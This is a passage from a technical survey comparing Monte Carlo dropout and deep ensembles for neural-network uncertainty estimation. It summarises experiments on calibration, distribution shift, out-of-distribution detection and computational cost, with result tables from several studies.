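Foong and colleagues also tested whether the missing uncertainty matters in practice. They used a dataset of 11,934 examples about naval propulsion and gave each model five random examples to start with. Fifty times, they added the example with the highest predicted variance and retrained. If the variance reflects ignorance, these examples should be more useful than random ones. The resulting errors on test data were as follows, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1:

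| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Dropout, random examples | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random examples | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Choosing examples by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. Choosing by dropout's variance tripled the error with one hidden layer and made little difference with more. They found that the variance did not fall in clusters from which the method had already taken many examples, so it kept picking more from those clusters. This fits Osband's objection better than the theorem about gaps. They chose this dataset because they had seen such methods fail on it, so the result shows that the failure can be severe, but not how common it is.

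Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found a similar pattern in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with no points in the middle of the range. Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. Uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data for both a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled directly. Dropout's variance was nearly constant throughout. Foong and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough in principle to represent a rise in the gap, so either training did not reach such a solution or a network of this size could not represent one.

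The second experiment of Djupskås and colleagues allows a comparison with actual errors, so it depends much less on the assumptions of a Gaussian process. They trained the models on a two-dimensional surface but left out the data from a circular region, where the surface had ripples the models had never seen. Dropout's errors in that region were large, but its variance was about the same as elsewhere and so did not reflect them.

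These are small artificial problems with one fixed dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before fully rejecting the method. The carbon dioxide experiment, in which the ReLU network's spread did grow far from the data, used much larger networks and tested them much further beyond the training range. It also tested them only past the end of the record. A ReLU network's output can keep growing there, which makes the masked versions diverge, but it has no such room to grow between two groups of data.

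Although the zero probability is a weakness of finite sets in general, a finite set can still show uncertainty in a gap in the data. It only needs two networks that agree on both sides of the gap and disagree in the middle. Djupskås and colleagues saw this when they trained several dropout networks from different random starts and combined their predictions. The variance increased in the gap and outside the data, much like that of the Bayesian models, because the separately trained networks differed most where data were scarce.

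### What the method costs

The best argument for Monte Carlo dropout is that it requires few extra resources. It works on any network that already contains dropout, without retraining or extra weights, whereas the usual variational methods double the number of parameters. The T passes are independent, so with enough hardware they can run in parallel and take no longer than a single pass. If dropout acts only before the last layer, as in the rotated-digit experiment, one can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last step. Concrete dropout adds very little computation per training step, and Gal and colleagues estimate that for a large vision network it can save weeks of tuning dropout rates by hand.

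Monte Carlo dropout saves less computing time when a suitable dropout rate must first be found. On the naval data, Gal and Ghahramani's method took 95 seconds per split of the data once good settings were known, but 276 seconds including the search for them, compared with 220 for probabilistic backpropagation. Xu and colleagues still regard Monte Carlo dropout as a useful baseline in 2026 because it is convenient, although they build their own method on variational inference with a separate variance for every weight. Combining several dropout networks restored the uncertainty in the gap, but each network must be trained from scratch, which loses most of the savings in computing time.

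## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually with the same architecture, trained independently on the same task. Its prediction is the average of theirs. The spread in their predictions comes only from the separate training, with no dropout masks at prediction time. People had long used ensembles to improve accuracy when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed using them to estimate uncertainty, mainly as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods.

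### The recipe

1. Choose a proper scoring rule as the loss. The usual log loss is one, so for most classifiers this step changes nothing.
2. Give each of M networks its own random starting weights. The default is M = 5.
3. Train each network on the full dataset, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Run a new input through all M networks and average the probabilities: p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x).

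The networks never interact, so with enough hardware they can all train at the same time.

Averaging the members' forecasts never gives a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores. Suppose two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the answer is yes. Their penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13 on average, while the averaged forecast of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09. The gap of 0.04 equals the variance of the two forecasts, and it would be the same if the answer were no. The more the members disagree, the more the ensemble improves on their average score. It may still do worse than its best member, as it does here.

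Averaging can also lower confidence. The ensemble's top probability equals the average of its members' top probabilities when they all prefer the same label, and is lower when they don't. This helps if the members are overconfident. But the ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members, so if they are well calibrated, it tends to be underconfident. The recent image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues found underconfident would probably become more so if ensembled. Temperature scaling of the averaged probabilities can correct this.

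The recipe has an optional extra, adversarial training. For each example x, the training program computes which direction of change in each input value would raise the loss, and moves every value a small step ε that way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The default ε is 1% of the range of that input. The network then trains on both x and x′ with the same label, which discourages abrupt changes in its predictions near the training examples. In tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, this helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added members. It made no significant difference on the regression datasets.

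### Why every network sees all the data

An older way to make ensemble members differ is bagging, which trains each member on its own random sample of N examples, drawn with replacement from the N available. A given example appears in a sample at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.632 for large N. With 50,000 training images, each network would see only about 31,600 different ones.

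Bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data, is useful when training on the same data always gives the same solution, because the members would otherwise be identical. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different random starts, so bagging removes more than a third of the distinct examples from each member's training set to produce variety the ensemble would have anyway. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse.

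The Bayesian bootstrap avoids discarding examples by giving each one a random weight in the loss. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, explain why this doesn't improve on a plain ensemble either. When a network is large enough to classify every training example correctly, the solution it approaches in training doesn't depend on the examples' weights, provided that the weights stay within bounds and the network, loss and training procedure meet certain conditions. A reweighted ensemble is then equivalent to a plain one, and their experiments showed little difference between the two.

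### Noise plus disagreement

For regression, where the network predicts a number, the usual squared-error loss gives no measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore give each network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and train it on the log loss of a bell curve with that mean and variance:

loss = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / 2σ²(x) + constant

Raising the variance shrinks the second term but increases the first. For an error of size e, the loss is lowest when σ² = e², so the network learns to predict the typical size of its squared errors for inputs like x.

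The ensemble's prediction is a mixture of M bell curves, with

mean: μ\* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

variance: σ\*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*²

Suppose two members predict 2 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The mixture has a mean of 3 and a variance of ((1 + 4) + (1 + 16))/2 − 9 = 2. Half of this variance is the noise that the members predict, and the other half comes from their disagreement.

For convenience, the recipe replaces the mixture with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance. This works well when the members' predictions are close. If two members predicted 2 and 14, the curve would have a variance of 37 and peak at 8, a value to which both members assign almost no probability.

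A simpler method, which many people had used, is to train several networks on squared error and take the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. That variance leaves out the noise in the data, so it can be far too small. On a dataset for predicting the year of a song, the 80% intervals from five such networks contained only about 20% of the true values, whereas networks that also learned the variance of the noise were well calibrated.

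### Results on regression and ImageNet

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the same ten regression datasets as Gal and Ghahramani and took the dropout results from their paper. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and lower is better in every column. (The log loss can be negative because the density of a narrow bell curve can exceed 1.)

| Dataset | Error, dropout | Error, ensemble | Log loss, dropout | Log loss, ensemble |
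|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.97 | 3.28 | 2.46 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.99 | 1.38 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.95 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.80 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 4.02 | 4.11 | 2.80 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
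| Song year | 8.85 | 8.89 | 3.59 | 3.35 |

The ensemble has the lower log loss on eight datasets, but dropout has the lower prediction error on eight. Several of these differences are well within the reported margins. On the Boston data, for instance, the error is 2.97 ± 0.85 for dropout and 3.28 ± 1.00 for the ensemble.

They suggest that the ensemble's errors are higher because it trains on log loss instead of squared error. Their additional results only partly support this. When they trained five networks on squared error, the error on the energy data fell from 2.09 to 1.61, slightly below dropout's, but the error on the yacht data rose from 1.58 to 2.78.

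The additional results also include a single network that learns its own variance, and it achieves much of the ensemble's advantage over dropout. On the energy data, the log loss is 1.99 for dropout, 1.61 for the single network and 1.38 for the ensemble of five. On the naval data, the single network's log loss is −5.65, so the whole improvement over dropout comes from learning the variance. The dropout method is at a disadvantage because it assumes the same noise for every input, which is unrelated to dropout masks or random starts. The results therefore support learning the variance more strongly than training five networks.

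The evidence for adding networks is clearer on ImageNet, where the members were copies of Inception, a large convolutional network:

| Networks | Error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The second network lowers the error by 1.7 percentage points, the next three by a total of 1.4, and the last five by a total of only 0.4. There is no dropout result to compare with because computing power was too limited to run other methods at this scale.

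### Digits and letters

The other main test used inputs that belong to none of the known classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. Any digit is the wrong answer for a letter, so a good method should spread its probability over many digits, which gives a high entropy.

Both methods had low entropy on ordinary digits, as they should. On letters, adding networks to the ensemble raised entropy much faster than adding passes to dropout did. Dropout still gave some letters an entropy close to zero, meaning that it assigned nearly all the probability to one digit. On a mix of digits and letters, dropout's accuracy was low even among predictions above a high confidence threshold, and the ensemble's was much higher. Dropout was similarly overconfident when trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects.

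The dropout rate in the digit test was 0.1, so each pass switched off only about 20 of the 200 units in a layer. The paper reports that a rate of 0.5 performed worse. Since the spread across masks depends directly on the rate, the result applies to dropout as configured in this test. Tests by other groups are needed to show how general it is.

The ensemble also gave a poor uncertainty estimate for the letter I, which looks like a 1. Its members agreed on it more than on any other letter, because they had all learned from the same digits that a vertical stroke is a 1, and nothing in those digits would lead one member to predict anything else.

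### Why different starts give different functions

The networks in an ensemble are not trained to disagree, but they do because they start from different random weights. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is one full setting of the weights. Training moves downhill from a random location. The landscape has many low places, and different starts lead to different ones.

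But different weights don't guarantee different predictions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the network's weights without changing any output. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions, measuring the share of test images that two networks labeled differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copies of a network saved at different points of one training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights had similar accuracy but disagreed far more often.

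Fort and colleagues also varied the weights around one trained network in four ways, including dropout and random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. The predictions stayed close to those of the original network. Larger changes to the weights produced more disagreement, but reduced accuracy more than separate training did. The advantage of separate training was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks. This is a reason to expect ensembles to do better than dropout, which only explores weights near a single solution.

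Earlier work had found curved paths between solutions along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues confirmed this and found that the predictions change along such a path while the accuracy stays about the same. They also tested separately the two sources of randomness in training, the starting weights and the order of the examples. Both contributed to the disagreement between networks, but the starting weights contributed more.

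Their analysis also gives a rough idea of how independent the members are. If two networks each label 90% of images correctly in a ten-class task and their errors are unrelated, they should disagree on about 19% of the images. Separately trained networks disagreed less than they would if their errors were unrelated, so they share some of their mistakes.

### Is an ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian method and considered this an advantage. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is true and assigns it more and more of the probability as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining several networks, which can work better if no setting is true.

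Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble is a good approximation to the Bayesian average. Ordinary training can be seen as the crudest approximation, since it uses only one setting of the network's weights. Five good settings from different parts of the loss landscape are better, because the Bayesian average includes many different explanations of the data, and settings with nearly identical predictions add little to it. In their view, approximating the average accurately doesn't require samples from the posterior, because a few well-chosen points can be enough, as in numerical integration.

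Each member of the ensemble is a single point, so this approximation misses the uncertainty around each solution. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a tutorial, lists this as the main drawback of ensembles. Wilson and Izmailov address it with MultiSWAG, which fits a bell curve around each member and averages over draws from all the curves. They report a significant improvement for a similar training time.

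Checking directly how well deep ensembles approximate Bayesian inference requires the true Bayesian answer for a network of realistic size. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came closer to that answer than anyone before by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, so the method serves only as a reference. They found that the predictions of deep ensembles differed from the reference but were closer to it than those of standard variational inference. Sampling weights by adding noise to ordinary training, which takes less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, came about as close as the ensembles.

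Two of their other findings complicate the argument. The reference method predicted better than deep ensembles on ordinary test data but did surprisingly badly under distribution shift. So if ensembles do well on shifted data, it is probably not because they resemble exact Bayesian inference. A single long run of the sampler also captured the variety of predictions on most test inputs nearly as well as several runs from different starts. This suggests that a thorough enough search from one start can find much of the variety, and that dropout and similar methods fall short because they cover too little of the landscape.

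Approximating the posterior more closely doesn't necessarily make an ensemble more useful. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) combined ensembles with dropout and similar noise, and approximated the posterior more accurately than plain ensembles in a number of settings. But *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that plain ensembles, once large enough, generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data.

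Others have looked for a Bayesian model under which an ensemble is exactly right. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) uses empirical Bayes, in which one chooses the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. A prior that fits the data as well as possible puts all its weight on the best-fitting settings, so the posterior does too. On this view, ensembles are the only Bayesian neural networks that average over their posterior exactly. But this prior rules out every setting that fits slightly less well, so it is hard to accept as a statement of ignorance.

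Wu and Williamson also use their equivalence to criticize ensembles. The Bayesian bootstrap assumes that all future data will repeat the training examples, so an ensemble makes the same assumption, which is clearly false. They propose training each member on altered images and on blends of two images with blended labels, so that the labels are less certain between the training examples. They report that this gives better predictions and calibration than plain ensembles on several image datasets.

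These papers disagree more about what to call ensembles than about how they behave. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still concludes that the method lacks the formal justification of traditional Bayesian approaches, so nobody can derive from theory that the disagreement among five networks is the right size.

### One larger network instead

Five networks use as much compute as one much larger network, which might perform just as well. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested two common beliefs about what the extra networks provide.

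Abe and colleagues found little support for the first belief, that disagreement separately signals unfamiliar data. Disagreement was higher on average for shifted images, but the individual members were also less certain about those images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain individually, disagreement was almost the same, and any differences were a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Under exact Bayesian inference, which they could carry out on a simpler problem, disagreement was higher on unfamiliar data even after this adjustment. They therefore advise caution about treating an ensemble's disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

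Abe and colleagues found no support for the second belief, that ensembles lose less performance than single networks when the data shift. They used 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and plotted performance on shifted images against performance on ordinary ones. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks in accuracy, log loss and Brier score. Under shift, they were no better calibrated than single networks with equal calibration on ordinary images. Mixing different architectures didn't help, and neither did substitutes that need less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout.

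They also matched an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new one. So the ensemble members mostly disagree on images that a larger network would also handle better.

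There are good replies to this, some of them from Abe and colleagues. They don't dispute that an ensemble performs better than its individual members, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, whereas training the same network again is simple and reliable. Also, someone who already uses the largest network they can train can't switch to a larger one.

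Their shifted datasets also kept the original classes, using new photographs of the same kinds of objects or pictures with added blur and fog. None contained inputs from outside those classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier, so disagreement could still be more informative when no answer is correct. A user who relies on the ensemble's total uncertainty loses nothing if its two parts rise together. The finding matters more for someone who uses disagreement alone, for instance to decide which new examples to label.

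### Disagreement in larger models

Even if larger networks replace ensembles, researchers could still build ensembles of large networks. Kirsch (2024) warns in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that the disagreement between these networks may become too small to be useful.

The argument starts from ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If the predictions of single networks have variance v around their long-run average, the averages of groups of M networks have variance v/M. As M grows, the group averages approach the same prediction, so the disagreement between them goes to zero, even on inputs that none of the networks has seen. The networks within each group still disagree, but the group averages don't show it. Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside a wide network, whose layers add up the contributions of many units much as an ensemble averages its members.

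To test the first part, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less on house-number images, and their disagreement became a somewhat less reliable way to tell these images from CIFAR-10 images. He considers the loss large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines. However, part of it may come from having fewer groups, since two predictions give a poorer estimate of disagreement than 24.

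The experiment with wide networks avoids this problem, since every ensemble had ten members. Kirsch trained networks of increasing width on handwritten digits. As width increased, the members disagreed less, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the closer agreement doesn't seem to reflect better knowledge.

Yet the AUROC for separating clothing from digits rose slightly with width. The disagreement scores had shrunk, but they ranked the inputs at least as well as before, so a user who set a new threshold for each width could still have told the two apart as reliably. This doesn't seem to hold everywhere, since Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found the same shrinkage but reported significantly worse detection for networks of this kind trained on CIFAR-10. It seems safest to set a new disagreement threshold and retest the ranking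 when moving from a small model to a large one.

Kirsch acknowledges that other mechanisms could explain the shrinkage in wide networks. His experiments don't cover large language models.

### Cheaper ensembles

The main drawback of an ensemble is the computation and memory it needs. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) explains that each member needs its own training, its own pass for every prediction and its own copy of the weights, so computation and memory both grow in proportion to the number of members, M.

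Saving copies of the network during a single run and using them as the ensemble members reduces training time. The copies still need M passes and M sets of weights, and they are much more alike than independently trained networks. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their disagreement on images of house numbers with a score based on the entropy split. Independent networks scored 0.384, copies from one run scored 0.153, and draws from a simple bell curve around one solution scored 0.034. A training schedule that repeatedly raises and lowers the step size, so that the network moves from one solution to another, also produced less variety than separate starts.

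Kirsch extracted an ensemble from a single trained network. For the widest digit network, he trained ten masks, each keeping a different part of the weights, to differ from one another while still fitting the training data. The ten parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. But their total entropy was worse than the original network's softmax entropy at detecting unfamiliar images of clothing.

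For large image classifiers he used a method that needed even less compute. These networks usually average their features over all regions of the picture before choosing a label. Without that step, the network makes a separate prediction for each region, and the regions can serve as ensemble members. With the standard ResNet architecture, rejecting the images with the most disagreement gave better accuracy and log loss than rejecting those with the highest softmax entropy, though calibration was worse. Most of the advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. Disagreement between regions also means something different from disagreement between networks, because a region showing only grass and one showing a dog can get different predictions even when there is no gap in what the network has learned.

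A third option, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest for devices with little memory, is to train one small network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. Prediction then takes only one network's compute, but all M members still have to be trained first. Because the small network learns only the average, a prediction of 50% could mean that the members all predicted 50% or that they split between 99% and 1%.

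## Dropout and ensembles compared on unfamiliar data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on the same data, then on versions of it that were steadily less like the training data. Their study and the retinopathy study below are the two main comparisons. Neither is fully independent, because Lakshminarayanan, who proposed deep ensembles, co-wrote the first, and Gal, who proposed Monte Carlo dropout, co-wrote the second.

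### Damaging the pictures in steps

Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet. They then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring them, each at five strengths, which gave 80 shifted test sets with known labels. Dropout used 128 passes per picture, and the ensemble had ten members. They also tested a form of dropout that needs less computation because it drops units only before the last layer, and a plain network with and without temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures.

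At low strengths, most of the methods had similar, low calibration errors. As the distortion grew, every method became less accurate and less well calibrated, but at different speeds. The table gives the median over the distorted test sets and, for ECE, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceed. (These Brier scores sum over the labels, so they can go up to 2.)

| | CIFAR-10 ECE, median | CIFAR-10 ECE, upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier, median | ImageNet ECE, median | ImageNet ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet Brier, median |
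|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout and the ensemble perform equally well at the median. On the harder distortions, dropout is hardly better than temperature scaling, and the ensemble is clearly better than both.

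Good calibration on clean pictures carried over poorly to damaged ones because a temperature is one fixed number. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time on clean pictures and the temperature brings its average confidence to 90%. If blur cuts accuracy to 50% but confidence only to 70%, the network is overconfident, and the temperature doesn't correct this because it isn't refitted. An ensemble's confidence can partly adjust, because its members tend to disagree more on damaged pictures, which lowers the average.

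Dropout's ImageNet results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary ranks dropout consistently above temperature scaling, which is true of ECE, but dropout's median Brier score is worse than the plain network's, and so is its log loss (3.05 against 2.91). Ovadia and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the other datasets but not on ImageNet, so a better dropout rate might have helped.

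They also tested whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger. Doubling the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high distortion. This seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues, who matched an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many, so the test doesn't settle whether size explains the ensemble's advantage.

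### Text, advertisements and bacteria

The ensemble also did best on most of the other data that Ovadia and colleagues tried. They trained text classifiers on ten of twenty newsgroup topics and tested them on a mixture that included the other ten. The ensemble had the best accuracy at a given confidence, though dropout used only five passes while the ensemble had ten members.

In the test on predicting ad clicks, a growing share of the categorical entries was replaced with random ones. The ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of the entries were random, after which dropout overtook it. Temperature scaling worsened the plain network's Brier score. On ECE, the ensemble was no better than the plain network (medians of 0.100 and 0.097), and dropout was best at 0.085.

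The hardest test used DNA sequences. The networks were trained on ten classes of bacteria, then tested on sequences from those ten and sixty others. The ensemble was again the best method, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

### Sending doubtful scans to a doctor

In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) tested uncertainty estimates by using them to choose which retinal scans to refer to a doctor. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Their networks, each with about 2.5 million weights, learned from 35,126 retinal photographs to distinguish moderate or worse disease from mild or no disease. The system refers the scans with the highest entropy and is scored only on the scans it keeps. They ran the shifted test on photographs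 from India, taken with different equipment and of a different population.

Dropout used a rate of 0.2 and 100 passes. The accuracies below are percentages, with standard errors between 0.5 and 1.7.

| | Familiar source, none referred | Familiar source, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
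| Ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |

The plain network is the trained dropout network with the masks turned off at prediction time. The two perform almost equally well on the familiar source before referral, so dropout's lead of about five points after referral comes mainly from picking better scans to refer. On the Indian scans, referring half by the plain network's confidence worked little better than referring half at random, which gave 76.9%. Temperature scaling couldn't have helped, because with two labels it doesn't change how the scans rank by confidence.

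Dropout and the ordinary ensemble each gained 5.5 points from referral on the Indian scans, so this test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Combining them gained 7.7 points, which fits the finding of Djupskås and colleagues that training networks separately restores some of the variation that dropout masks miss.

Only 19.2% of the familiar test scans show the disease, so a network could reach 80.8% accuracy by labelling every scan healthy. Filos and colleagues therefore also measured AUC, which is how well each network ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones among the scans it kept, on a scale where 50 is chance. With half of the Indian scans referred, the AUC was 76.3 for the plain network, 79.9 for dropout, 80.8 for the ensemble and 82.3 for the combination.

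### Where the plain softmax was enough

A plain network's confidence is sometimes better than that. Weiss and Tonella compared ensembles of up to 50 members, up to 100 dropout passes and plain softmax scores as supervisors, which are monitors that reject doubtful predictions. They tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. On ImageNet they used pretrained networks and could test only dropout and plain softmax scores. They set each threshold on ordinary validation data so that the supervisor would reject only about 1%, 5% or 10% of the inputs the network handled correctly. Developers also have to set thresholds on ordinary data, because they can't collect unfamiliar inputs in advance.

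On corrupted digits, the plain network was right 76% of the time. With the threshold at the 10% setting, most supervisors of any type raised accuracy on accepted inputs above 95%. On ordinary digits, filtering by plain softmax scores raised accuracy from 97% to nearly 100% while accepting about 88% of the inputs, so a developer with a problem this easy has little to gain from running fifty networks.

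Weiss and Tonella combine the two numbers into one score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted inputs and the share accepted:

S₁ = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/acceptance)

On the ordinary digits, the supervisor's near-perfect accuracy at 88% acceptance gives a score of about 0.94. Accepting every input at 97% accuracy gives about 0.98, so the supervisor lowers the score. A hospital would probably still prefer the supervisor, because errors matter more there than rejected inputs. A version of the score with adjustable weights allows for such preferences, and the choice of weights can decide which system scores higher.

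### Judging distance from one photograph

Rodríguez-Puigvert, Martínez-Cantín and Civera (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth*, tested both methods on a regression task, estimating the distance to every pixel of an indoor scene. They trained on 210,000 computer-generated images of 700 rooms and tested on 300 other rooms, a much milder change than a new hospital. The network has an encoder, which condenses the picture into features, and a decoder, which builds the depth map from them. They compared an ensemble of 18 networks with dropout in different parts of the encoder and decoder, using 64 passes.

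The ensemble had the best uncertainty scores, while dropout throughout the encoder had the smallest depth errors and the second-best uncertainty scores. The placement of the dropout mattered a lot. One measure compares the ranking of pixels by uncertainty with their ranking by actual error, and is zero when the two match. Dropout throughout the encoder scored about 0.10, and all the other placements tested on these images scored between 0.12 and 0.14, including the decoder, where earlier depth studies had put it. A poor result for dropout may therefore be due to its placement rather than to the method in general.

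The calibration scores from Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues need more caution than their ordering of the pixels. The measure averages the gap between the stated and actual coverage of prediction intervals, so it cannot exceed 0.5, and all the dropout versions scored between 0.48 and 0.50. Taken at face value, these scores are almost the worst possible, yet they describe their uncertainty estimates as reasonably well calibrated. Either the intervals were very poor or the calculation differs from the definition.

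### A 2026 benchmark without deep ensembles

Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, compared ten existing methods with one of their own. In the main test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to tell its pictures from those of CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The existing methods include dropout with ten passes, temperature scaling and SWAG, which draws networks from a bell curve fitted to the weights late in training. They don't include deep ensembles, so the benchmark can't be used to compare dropout with ensembles. It does provide some evidence on whether a plain network corrected after training can match dropout.

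Temperature scaling matched dropout on the proper scores. Its log loss was 0.410 and its Brier score 0.198, against 0.421 and 0.201 for dropout, and these differences are within the spread over three training runs. Dropout had a slightly lower ECE (0.019 against 0.027) and was much better at detecting the unfamiliar pictures, with an AUROC of 0.842 against 0.777. The best detector, with an AUROC of 0.861, was a classifier that places its classes in a curved space, but its ECE was poor, at 0.092.

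VOLTA, the new method, is a single network with temperature scaling. It had the lowest ECE, 0.010, and an AUROC of 0.802. The comparison was uneven because VOLTA starts from features that a larger network learned on ImageNet, while the baselines are mostly small networks trained from scratch. The paper also gives inconsistent ECEs for dropout, above 0.04 in the discussion of the results and 0.0185 in the main table. Its most useful finding may come from a side experiment, in which Ray and Srivastava ran a fuller version of VOLTA with several dropout passes and then with one ordinary pass. No score changed significantly, so the extra passes seem to have added nothing on top of good features.

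### How far the rankings carry

The best method can depend on which shift the experimenter chooses. Ovadia and colleagues found that variational inference, which learns a spread for every weight, beat both dropout and ensembles by a wide margin on heavily rotated or shifted digits. On advertisements it did so badly that they left it out of the plots. Filos and colleagues found that dropout did better than variational inference on the retina scans, although an earlier ranking on small regression datasets had put variational inference well above dropout. A result on artificial blur is therefore only weak evidence about how a method will do with a new camera or a new group of patients.

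The comparison also depends on the metric, as dropout's mixed results on ImageNet show. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of any method. But a method can produce high entropy on unfamiliar inputs by making all its predictions less confident, including those on familiar inputs, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate success.

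Part of an ensemble's advantage comes from better accuracy. If a network is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 75%, its calibration gap is 0.15. An ensemble that is right 65% of the time with the same confidence has a gap of 0.10, even if it is no better at telling which answers are wrong. The Brier score and log loss also improve with accuracy. The retina test largely avoids this problem because the methods start with similar accuracy, and it is the test in which ensembles have the smallest advantage over dropout.

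Most of these networks also date from a time when overconfidence was the usual fault. Averaging tends to lower confidence, so the ranking by ECE is the 2019 result least likely to hold for recent networks that are already underconfident.

### What each method costs

For an ordinary network, with k dropout passes or M ensemble members, the costs are:

| | Training runs | Sets of weights to store | Passes per prediction |
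|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with temperature scaling | 1, plus a quick fit | 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | 1 | 1 | 1, plus k − 1 repeats of the last layer |
| Dropout | 1 | 1 | k |
| Ensemble | M | M | M |

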